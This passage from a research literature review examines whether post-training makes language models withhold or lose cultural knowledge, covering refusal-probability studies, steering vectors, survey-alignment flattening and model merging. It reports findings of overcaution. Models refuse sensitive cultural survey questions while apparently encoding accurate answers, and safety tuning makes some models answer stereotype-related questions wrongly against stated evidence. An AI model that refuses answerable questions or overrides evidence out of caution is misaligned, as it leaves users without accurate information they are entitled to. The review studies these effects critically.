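No published study seems to have tracked an internal truth direction or the entropy neurons through model merging. Work on merging has measured only outputs. Hu and colleagues merged instruct models with their own base models and recovered much of the lost calibration. On GPQA, a merge with 70% of the weight on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.065 and an accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 0.320 and 29.1% for the instruct model alone. The best proportions differed between tests, so choosing them after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is, though an equal-weight merge also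 did well across tests. Giving the base model more weight made the outputs more toxic.

These merges undo part of post-training, so they are weak evidence about combining several specialists. *MergeHEIR* (2026) reports that merging models that handle both images and text systematically increases hallucination. The closest evidence on individual facts comes from Rahamim and colleagues. Their single-fact corrections often disappeared when merged with others, but they too tested only the models' answers. If features average roughly linearly, a truth direction that all the parents inherited from their base model should survive a merge, while a fact taught to only one parent would weaken. Running Du and colleagues' probes and steering tests on merged models would check both predictions.

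## The case that cultural knowledge survives but is withheld

Post-training may also affect what a model writes about the values and customs of different countries. If a model refuses to say how people in Egypt view homosexuality, it may never have learned their views, may have lost that knowledge in later training, or may still encode it but have learned not to state it. Several recent studies support the last explanation, which resembles the "wrapper" account of fine-tuning, though most of their evidence comes from models that had already been post-trained.

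### How studies measure culture

Knowledge of a culture is harder to test than knowledge of a city's location, because people in the same country often disagree. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) separates factual knowledge about a culture from the culture's values, which are the principles people use to judge and guide behaviour.

Local facts and norms are the easier part of cultural knowledge to test. A researcher can ask which of two first names is more common in Turkey, or whether a custom exists in a given place. *CultureForest* (2026) counts a model as knowing a norm only if it labels the norm true and its negation false. The paper separately tests whether the model can use the norm in reasoning.

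Researchers usually measure a model's values by comparing its answers with surveys such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. A national average hides disagreement within the country and covers only the topics on the questionnaire. It also reflects what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they do.

Models' answers to such surveys are unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted the answers of five leading models by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

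Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions, varying the wording and random seed. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, a single model's answers varied more across wordings and seeds than the models' answers differed from one another. Llama-3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, so the researchers could not score it on them.

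### Reading an answer from a refusal

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural information in such refusals. They gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and compared the results with 1.53 million survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a citizen of a country, and others asked how an average citizen would answer.

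The researchers classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive ones cover topics that Western safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. They scored each answer by its distance from the country's survey average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option).

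A refusal contains no answer to score, so they used the model's probabilities for the first token of its response. They kept only the probabilities of the answer options, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a model starts a refusal with "I", but gives probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5% and 2% to the options 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, for an average answer of 2.8. If the survey average is 3.1, the score is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.90.

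On the sensitive questions, refusals scored 0.718 and freely given answers scored 0.690. Refusals scored higher in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed an accurate answer but safety training blocks it.

### How strong the evidence for a veto is

The difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. It also compares two kinds of prediction, an average over several options when the model refuses and a single option when it answers. If a model is split evenly between 2 and 3 and the survey average is 2.5, the averaged prediction gets a perfect score, while either single answer loses 0.17.

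Zahraei and colleagues removed this mismatch in a second comparison, which used averaged predictions for both groups and compared refusals with answers to the same question. They found an advantage for refusals of 0.025 (p = 0.025) on the sensitive questions and none on the others. But this test pools different models and countries. Models refused most often when asked about Palestine, where their answers were also the most accurate, so the mix of countries could account for part of the advantage.

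Another test measured how closely the full set of probabilities matched the spread of survey answers. Pooled across models, the match was again closer for refusals on the sensitive questions. It was also closer for refusals in 11 of the 17 instruction-tuned models taken individually, though chance alone would produce a count of 11 or more about one time in six.

The first token may also be a poor guide to what a model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often do not match the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found them especially unreliable on sensitive topics. Zahraei and colleagues found that the most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time, but they could check this only where the model had answered.

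For one model, reversing the labels of the answer options changed the score for a sensitive question by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap the study was meant to explain. The study therefore treats the score as meaningful only when averaged over many questions.

Errors in detecting refusals do not seem to explain the gap. Zahraei and colleagues estimate that 36.5% of the responses their automated judge labelled as refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Leaving these out increased the gap to 0.030.

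A wider set of questions gave only partial support. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and the top quarter contained 222 questions, including the original 29. On this set, the average scores of refusals and answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.994). The full probabilities were still closer to the survey data for refusals than for answers, but the gap was less than half as large as before. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto affects only topics that safety training directly targets. That is plausible, but they proposed it to explain this result and have not tested it on new questions.

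Some of the withheld answers may not be specifically cultural. One OLMo-32B model refused to answer as an Egyptian when asked whether terrorism can be justified. When asked how the average Egyptian would answer, it chose 1 ("never"), close to the survey average of 1.1. A model could give that answer without any knowledge of Egypt. Zahraei and colleagues also found that, in most models, the probabilities behind refusals showed little or no preference for the majority view in the country named in the prompt over the majority views in other countries.

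### Refusals and accuracy during training

If safety training only blocks answers, refusals should increase without making the remaining answers less accurate. OLMo-32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage, roughly fits this pattern on the sensitive questions:

| Version | Refusals | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
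| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled after SFT, while the answers' score rose and then held steady. The base model's 20.5% probably includes many failures to give a usable answer, since base models don't reliably follow instructions.

Each version's score covers only the questions it answered. A model that lost knowledge in later training could therefore keep a high score by refusing the questions it would have got wrong. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the smaller OLMo-7B by comparing only cases that every version had answered. The score still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO, which is good evidence that training did not damage those answers, though the comparison excludes the questions that later versions refused.

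Post-training does not inevitably make models refuse. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy of the 26 models on the sensitive ones.

### Suppression and biased encoding

Zahraei and colleagues argue that some cultural errors have a different cause. They divide the 29 sensitive questions into three groups:

- **Suppression (11 questions).** Models often refuse, but are fairly accurate when they answer.
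- **Biased encoding (9 questions).** Models answer readily, but their answers differ from the survey data. Most of these questions concern gender equality.
- **No clear problem (9 questions).** Models seldom refuse and are fairly accurate.

The distinction matters because a different prompt might elicit a withheld answer, while correcting a biased one probably requires further training. Asking the model how an average citizen would answer, instead of asking it to answer as one, lowered refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. The remaining refusals then scored worse than the answers, reversing the earlier pattern, as one would expect if the new wording had elicited mostly accurate answers.

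The evidence for the groups is weaker. A clustering method separated the often-refused questions from the rest, but the researchers chose the cutoff between accurate and inaccurate answers themselves. They describe questions about LGBTQ+ people as a typical case of suppression and questions about gender equality as a typical case of bias, yet models scored 0.58 on both topics when they answered. The topics differ mainly in how often models refused, which was 42% of the time for LGBTQ+ people and 22% for gender equality.

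### Looking for the veto inside the model

To find a mechanism, Zahraei and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B, another open model. One feature was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, fewer than 0.4% of the moderate ones and none of the benign ones. They removed this feature and used the logit lens to see which number on the answer scale the layer then favoured.

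They repeated this with 30 SAEs trained from different random starts, each time removing the feature that best picked out sensitive questions. The favoured number rose by 0.292 on average but rose in only 16 of the 30 runs, so some large increases must account for most of the average. A higher number is not necessarily closer to the survey data, and this test did not measure refusals. Removing the feature never affected benign questions, as expected if the feature is inactive on them.

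Zahraei and colleagues suggest that DPO created the feature, because they found a similar effect in the version of Tulu saved after DPO. They did not run the same test on the earlier SFT version, so the feature may have existed before DPO. In OLMo and Llama models, removing the corresponding feature had no reliable effect.

They also trained probes to predict how answers to the same question differ between countries. In early layers, the probes explained 6% to 14% of this variation. In the last layers, R² was negative, which they interpret as a sign that safety training reverses the encoding of cultural differences. But a negative R² means only that a probe predicted worse than a constant guess, which can happen if it overfits. They probed seven post-trained models and no base model, so they could not show that post-training caused the pattern.

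Zahraei and colleagues' interventions during text generation are better evidence that models withhold cultural knowledge, since the interventions made models refuse more or less often without retraining. They think training probably both makes models withhold this knowledge and partly counteracts its encoding, with withholding having the larger effect on sensitive questions.

### Local knowledge that a prompt can bring out

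Other studies show that models can encode local knowledge they do not normally use, even when they are not refusing to answer. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local. They compared questions asked in the local language with English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

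Naming the country in the prompt produced more local answers than writing the prompt in the country's language. The difference was 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B, 22 in Gemma 2 27B, 37 in Llama 3.1 8B and 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

Veselovsky and colleagues then subtracted Gemma 2 9B's average hidden vector for prompts without a country from its average for prompts with one. Adding the resulting vector in a later layer made the model give more local answers even when the prompt named no country:

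| Type of question | Local language only | With the vector added | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by an AI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The improvement was large for cities and names but small for the broader questions. A vector computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities to 67%, so it captured something more general than names. The improvement was similar when the options came from several cultures, which suggests that the vector did more than steer the model away from American answers.

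Naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, while adding the vector preserved more of their variety.

These results show that the knowledge is available, but not that post-training suppresses it. Someone who asks a question in French may not live in France, so an answer that doesn't fit France is not always a failure. Veselovsky and colleagues did not test how the gap changes during training. A pretraining dataset dominated by English could produce the gap without any safety training.

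Such interventions work more easily on some models than on others. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that adding vectors shifted the values expressed by some models but had less effect on others.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) found a larger gap between what probes could read and what models wrote. The study tested 18 open models on 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in ten cultures. On average, a probe identified a figure's culture with 79% accuracy. Models picked the right figure from ten options 67% of the time, but named it without options only 26% of the time.

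The researchers conclude that models encode the cultural distinctions but fail to express them. However, the probe had an easier task, because the prompt already contained the figure's name, and recognising a name as Finnish is easier than recalling the name of a Finnish god. The spelling of the names alone identified the culture with 60% accuracy. The difference between 67% and 26% is better evidence of knowledge that models fail to express, though listing the options also helps a model that has only partly learned the name. Chelombitko and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so the gap may predate it.

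### Safety training that overrides evidence

Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Wrong Kind of Right*, did compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but on American social stereotypes rather than national cultures. They adapted BBQ, a test of social bias, into 2,032 pairs of short stories with a yes-or-no question. In one example, parents distrust a babysitter who has been a bad influence on their children. The babysitter is a transgender woman in one version and a man in the other. The model has to say whether this person is untrustworthy with children, and the story supports "yes" in both versions.

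Deng and colleagues measured how often a model got the stereotype-related version wrong after getting the other version right. They call this "misfired alignment". The rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9% across 25 models and was zero for the people they tested.

In seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, this error was significantly more common than the opposite one, in which the model gets only the stereotype-related version right. GPT-5.4 made the first error in 17.6% of the relevant pairs and the opposite error in 6.4%. Adding a sentence such as "It is not okay to assume..." before the stereotype-related story made the first error more common in all 25 models. Caution about stereotypes can therefore make a model answer wrongly even when the prompt plainly states the evidence.

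The rate rose from 1.3% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 6.2% in the instruct version, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers treat the Mistral-7B comparison as inconclusive because the base model got most of the questions wrong.

The Llama result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The right answer is always "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" makes no errors of this kind. The base model got 98.4% of the stories without a stereotype right, but it may have been answering "yes" to almost everything. The instruct version made the opposite error equally often, at 6.2%, so its errors may reflect general inconsistency.

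Deng and colleagues also examined the internals of the same three instruct models, using 30 failures from each. With the logit lens, they found that a middle layer favoured "yes" before the last layer produced "no" in 87% of failures in Llama, 97% in Gemma and 50% in Mistral. Switching off ten attention heads changed the answer to "yes" in 83% of Llama's failures and 80% of Mistral's, but only 17% of Gemma's.

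This suggests that, at least in Llama and Mistral, a few components can override an answer the model could otherwise give. The heads might also push towards "no" on any question, whether or not it involves a stereotype. Questions whose correct answer is "no" would help rule this out, but the comparison set contained only questions the models had correctly answered "yes".

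## The case that training flattens or overwrites cultural differences

Training can push a model towards the same answer for everyone without making it refuse any questions. The model may then match survey respondents better on average but stop distinguishing people from different countries. Several studies report this flattening, and some attribute it to training that overwrites what the model had learned. Most of the studies measured only the models' answers, which can be the same for every country even when the underlying probabilities differ.

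### Closer to the survey, but more alike

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The training set had about 24,000 examples from 20 people per country. They then had each model answer 31 questions in the role of 80 other respondents from each country. The prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

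They scored the models on agreement with the real respondents, which they call cultural alignment, and on diversity between countries. Both scores use the similarity S between two answers a and b. For a question with k ordered options,

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1).

For unordered options, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Agreement is the average S between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for two people from different countries. If a model answers 1 as a Nigerian and 3 as a Uruguayan on a four-point scale, 1 − S is 2/3 for that pair. The researchers report both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

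Fine-tuning raised agreement in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply:

| Model | Diversity, before | Diversity, after | Different answers per question, before | Different answers per question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
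| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | 37.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data gave similar results, with diversity scores of 0.5 to 10.6.

Part of this fall may come from how the scores work. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 90% in another answer "yes" to a question. A model that has learned these figures exactly, but always gives its most probable answer, will answer "yes" for everyone, scoring 75 for agreement and 0 for diversity. If it instead picked answers at random with the right probabilities, its diversity score would be 42, the same as the real population's, but its agreement score would drop to 67. Zhang and colleagues always used the most probable answer, so a model could raise its agreement score by giving everyone the same answer.

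The human score of 37.9 also includes disagreement unrelated to culture. If two countries are each evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a person from one will disagree with a person from the other half the time. This gives a diversity score of 50, even though both countries have the same split of opinion.

But the models also converged on answers that were not the best guess. On trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. "Trust somewhat" would have scored better, because an answer that more than half of people choose is always the closest on average. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the models' answer is a compromise close to several common ones. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave almost everyone the same answer to each question, but its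 answers matched the most common human choice only 56% of the time. "Anchoring to the majority", as the researchers describe it, therefore explains only part of the convergence.

The researchers also warn that fine-tuning harms under-represented groups, citing the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst. After training on data from all 14 countries, the models' agreement with this group fell in three models and rose in three. It fell in all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia, so the dominance of those two countries can't be the cause.

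### Fewer active neurons

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a small part of the network. For each question, they identified the 100 most active MLP neurons in every layer, then pooled these neurons across all the questions. If N₀ is the pooled set before fine-tuning and N₁ the set afterwards, the share retained is

|N₀ ∩ N₁| / |N₀|.

This share was below 10% in most cases. In most models, there were fewer than half as many newly added neurons as there were neurons in the original set, so the new set was also smaller.

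In this comparison, fewer active neurons correlate with less diverse answers, but the researchers say it is not a "rigorous causal validation". The narrower set of neurons may result from the uniform answers, because a model that is about to give everyone the same answer probably activates many of the same neurons near the output. To test for a causal effect, a researcher could restore the original activity of the lost neurons and check whether the answers become more varied.

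The cutoff also matters because a neuron that drops from 100th to 101st place leaves the set for that question, even if its activity has hardly changed. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer, so the top 100 are fewer than 1% of them. Pooling over questions reduces this problem, but the study has no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated data to show how much the top 100 would change anyway.

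The number of neurons is also a poor measure of what the researchers call "rank", the space available to cultural information. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Ten neurons that vary independently therefore provide more directions than a thousand that always rise and fall together, which provide only one.

The low overlap is surprising because Gain and colleagues' translation specialists, after far more training, had neuron activation rates with cosine similarities usually above 0.98. Both results could be correct, since Gain and colleagues compared specialists with one another and included every neuron. Fine-tuning might change which neurons are most active while leaving the overall pattern similar. Comparing all the neurons in Zhang and colleagues' models before and after training would test this.

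### Earlier signs of convergence

The idea that fine-tuning can make a model's cultural values more alike dates back to at least 2024. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained mT5-small, an early multilingual model, on a few thousand sentences in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian. They tested it before and after training with 237 fill-in-the-blank statements based on the World Values Survey, in 13 languages. With 2,000 training sentences, 7% to 35% of the answers changed when the text came from Wikipedia or the news, and 9% to 43% changed when it came from the Bible or the Quran.

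Only 14% of these changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. Training on a single language made the model's answers in the 13 test languages very similar. Training on all four together kept the answers more distinct, and the differences between languages corresponded better to differences between countries. However, the model's answers matched the survey poorly both before and after training, so some of the differences that disappeared may not have been cultural knowledge.

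Preference training may also reduce variety among the people a model simulates. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had models with 7 billion parameters simulate 150 people, each choosing a colour twice for each of 199 words. If people have different ideas about a word, two people's answers should differ more than one person's two answers do. This gap averaged 15.82 in real people and was smaller in every model. Preference training lowered it by a further 0.495 on average, a small effect compared with the human score.

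The study also estimated the probability that a simulated group held more than one concept of an animal or politician. For real people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for simulated groups by 0.079 on average, with the Gemma models as a partial exception. Some of the model pairs shared only a base model, so differences in their supervised fine-tuning could have contributed. The study measured variety between individuals, using data mainly from people in the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about cultures.

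Training a separate model for each culture may not prevent flattening. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained one LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures on survey answers, then tested every adapter on classifying offensive text from every culture. For each culture, they divided its own adapter's score by the best score any adapter achieved, then averaged the ten results. The average would be 1 if every culture's own adapter scored best. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.76. Adding short stories about social norms to the training data raised it to 0.89, but adding Wikipedia articles as well lowered it to 0.76 again.

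Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that survey training makes cultures more alike. But if all ten adapters were identical, each would tie for best on every test and the score would be a perfect 1. A score of 0.76 therefore means that another culture's adapter often did better, not that the adapters had become identical. Survey answers may simply be poor training data for recognising offensive text.

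### Sharing facts across languages at the expense of local answers

Making a model equally capable in every language can also flatten cultural differences as a side effect. A model should give the same boiling point of water in English and Greek, but a different emergency phone number. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested whether methods that improve answers to universal questions worsen answers to local ones. "Cross-lingual alignment" here means making a model treat different languages more similarly, not safety training.

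They applied four methods to the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3:

- **Multilingual instruction tuning** trains the model on English questions and answers translated into the other languages.
- **Middle-layer alignment** adds a training objective that makes the middle-layer vectors of a sentence and its translation more similar to each other than to those of unrelated sentences.
- **Cross-lingual optimisation** adapts DPO to prefer an answer in the language of the question over the same answer in another language.
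- **English steering** leaves the weights unchanged. It adds the average difference between the vectors for English questions and their translations to a middle layer while the model runs.

The researchers plotted each method on what they call a transfer-localization plane. The vertical axis shows the change in accuracy on universal questions from a translated version of MMLU. The horizontal axis shows the change in accuracy on questions about everyday life in particular countries, with the country's name removed so that only the language indicates which country is meant. A method in the top left improves universal answers but makes local ones worse. The table gives averages over Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

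| Method | Universal questions | Change | Local questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | – | 47.6% | – |
| English steering | 59.1% | +0.3 | 47.0% | −0.6 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7% | +0.9 | 46.9% | −0.7 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8% | +1.9 | 44.3% | −3.4 |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% | +2.3 | 45.0% | −2.7 |

On average, every method improved answers to universal questions and worsened answers to local ones. When a local question had an answer associated with Britain or the United States, the three trained models chose that answer more often as training progressed.

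One explanation is that training on translated English answers teaches the model to give a Greek speaker the same content as an English speaker, including any local assumptions in the original. The two methods with the largest effects also used a learning rate ten times that of multilingual instruction tuning, so the training objectives may not explain the whole difference.

The local test also defines a right answer narrowly. Answers must fit Spain when the question is in Spanish and Algeria when it is in Arabic, so an answer that suits Mexico or Egypt counts as wrong. Arabic had the largest loss from cross-lingual optimisation, 7.2 points. Some of this loss could come from answers that fit another Arabic-speaking country rather than from less knowledge of Algeria.

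### How much steering restores

Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers with Veselovsky and colleagues' method, which adds a "localizing" vector that captures the effect of naming the country. This vector worked best at layer 28 of 48, whereas English steering had worked best at layer 20. In the model with multilingual instruction tuning, adding the vector at layer 20 raised local accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%, while adding it at layer 28 raised local accuracy to 54.5%. Accuracy on universal questions hardly changed.

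The difference between layers is much clearer for local answers than for universal ones, because English steering improved universal accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. Layer 28 is only 58% of the way through the network, so "deeper" here doesn't mean the last layers, where fine-tuning usually changes vectors most.

Adding the vector at layer 28 also raised local accuracy from 47.6% to 55.3% in the original model and from 44.3% to 51.9% in the model with cross-lingual optimisation. With steering, the second model did better than the unsteered original, but it was still 3.4 points behind the steered original.

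Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses some cultural knowledge and permanently erases some. Neither claim follows from the steering results. The vector added about 7.6 points to both models, including the unaligned one, so the gain does not show that the vector restored knowledge that alignment had suppressed. The vector may instead have supplied a clue about the country that the question lacked.

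The remaining gap is also weak evidence of erasure. The researchers computed the vectors from only 100 examples per language and used one fixed strength, so a better intervention might recover more. The gap also shrank from 7.2 to 4.4 points in Arabic but grew from 3.2 to 5.1 in Korean. Putting the country's name back into the questions would be a more direct test. If the aligned model then did as well as the original, it would still have the local knowledge, and only its guess about which country was meant would have changed.

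### Less cultural content in later training data

Later training may also weaken cultural knowledge because its data contain little cultural content. In *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cohere Labs used a language model to label such content in 5.6 million texts from public datasets. They found it in 65% of the pretraining documents, 12% of the SFT prompts, 18% of the preference-training prompts and under 1% of the prompts for training reasoning. The share rose between SFT and preference training, so the decline was not steady, although they describe it that way.

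Much of the fall comes from a change in subject matter. Maths accounted for about 42% of the SFT prompts but less than 0.1% of the pretraining documents. Even within the humanities and arts, though, the cultural share fell from 88% in pretraining to 49% in SFT and 36% in preference training.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages, and longer texts are more likely to mention something cultural. They also sampled up to 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so small languages make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full dataset. The labels are also uncertain, since the model's agreement with human labels on English texts was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

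Later training data can contain more cultural content. The same method found it in 68% of the Aya dataset, whose examples were written by a multilingual community. But choosing more cultural examples is not enough to improve a model. Fine-tuning a 3.35-billion-parameter model on only the cultural part of an SFT dataset raised its score on a test of social norms by 0.2 points and lowered its maths score by 5 points.

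Keeping all the data and adding labels for culture, location and subject worked better. Adding the labels raised the score on social norms by 8 points compared with training on the same data without them. It left the maths score unchanged and lowered the score on everyday cultural knowledge by 1 point.

The study measured what later training could teach a model but didn't measure what the model forgot. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining is overwritten, and a shortage of cultural examples doesn't imply that this knowledge is lost. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, new facts did the most damage when they resembled the old ones. If the same holds for culture, training on maths might damage a model's knowledge of one country's customs less than training on another country's customs would.

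### Merging models from different cultures

Merging could also flatten cultural differences by diluting what each parent model learned about its own culture. In the closest test, which used music, Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos (2025, *CultureMERT*) started with MERT, a small audio model trained mainly on Western music. They trained separate versions on Turkish, Hindustani, Carnatic (South Indian) and Greek music, then combined them by task arithmetic.

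To evaluate each model, the researchers froze its weights and trained a small network to predict labels, such as instruments and melodic modes, from its hidden vectors. The merged model averaged 69.1 across six datasets and two measures, close to the 69.3 of a single model trained on all four traditions. The original model averaged 66.1, and the four specialists averaged between 66.8 and 68.3. On one of the measures, the merged model also scored slightly higher than each specialist on the specialist's own tradition.

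The merged model's vectors therefore still contained a lot of information about each tradition. However, Kanatas and colleagues did not compare them with the specialists' vectors, and they trained a new classifier for every model, so the information could have changed form. The result also depended on adding only a fifth of each task vector. Adding the full task vectors gave poor results on every dataset.

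There is less evidence for language models. *Cultural Palette* (2024) compares merging with training on several cultures together. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) keeps a separate adapter for each culture and chooses between them for each input, instead of combining weights. Work on layer swapping has focused on other skills. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combines the top and bottom layers of a model tuned on a language with the middle layers of one tuned on maths, and *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) applies the idea to long chains of reasoning.

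No published study seems to have compared the hidden vectors of language models tuned on different cultures with those of a model merged from them, or swapped layers between the tuned models. Merging them may be risky, since Gain and colleagues found that merging translation models failed badly when each was trained to write a different language. Models that all answer in English about different countries might merge better, but this needs testing.

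### Whether suppression and flattening conflict

The evidence for suppression and for flattening mostly concerns different kinds of training. Zahraei and colleagues' "alignment veto" concerns refusals, which they attribute to safety training, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate survey respondents. The measures also differ. Zahraei and colleagues scored how close an answer was to a country's average. If neighbouring countries hold similar views, a model could score well by giving one answer for the whole region, but its diversity score would be zero. Conversely, a model can give everyone the same most probable answer while its probabilities still differ between countries.

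Wrong answers alone don't show that a model has lost knowledge. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked models what someone should do in everyday situations in 75 countries, sometimes adding a false statement about local customs. With the false statement in the prompt, only 14.2% of Gemma-3-12B's answers fitted the real custom, compared with 68.0% without it. When the researchers stopped later tokens from drawing on the statement, the share rose to 66.5%. The model still had the knowledge, but the false statement had overridden it.

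They also found that fine-tuning can make models use cultural knowledge more reliably. After training on examples with false statements, 85% to 93% of answers matched the real custom despite such a statement, even for countries not in the training data. The models may partly have learned to recognise how the false statements were worded. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to flatten cultural differences if its examples reward answers that differ between countries.

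Suppression and flattening would have different effects, which could be tested by comparing the same model before and after training. If training only suppresses cultural knowledge, naming the country, steering or a little retraining should restore the original model's accuracy. If training has overwritten the knowledge, the gap should remain, and relearning should take about as long as it would for a model that never had it. Han and colleagues' steering experiment comes closest to this test, but a single vector is too limited to distinguish between the two explanations.
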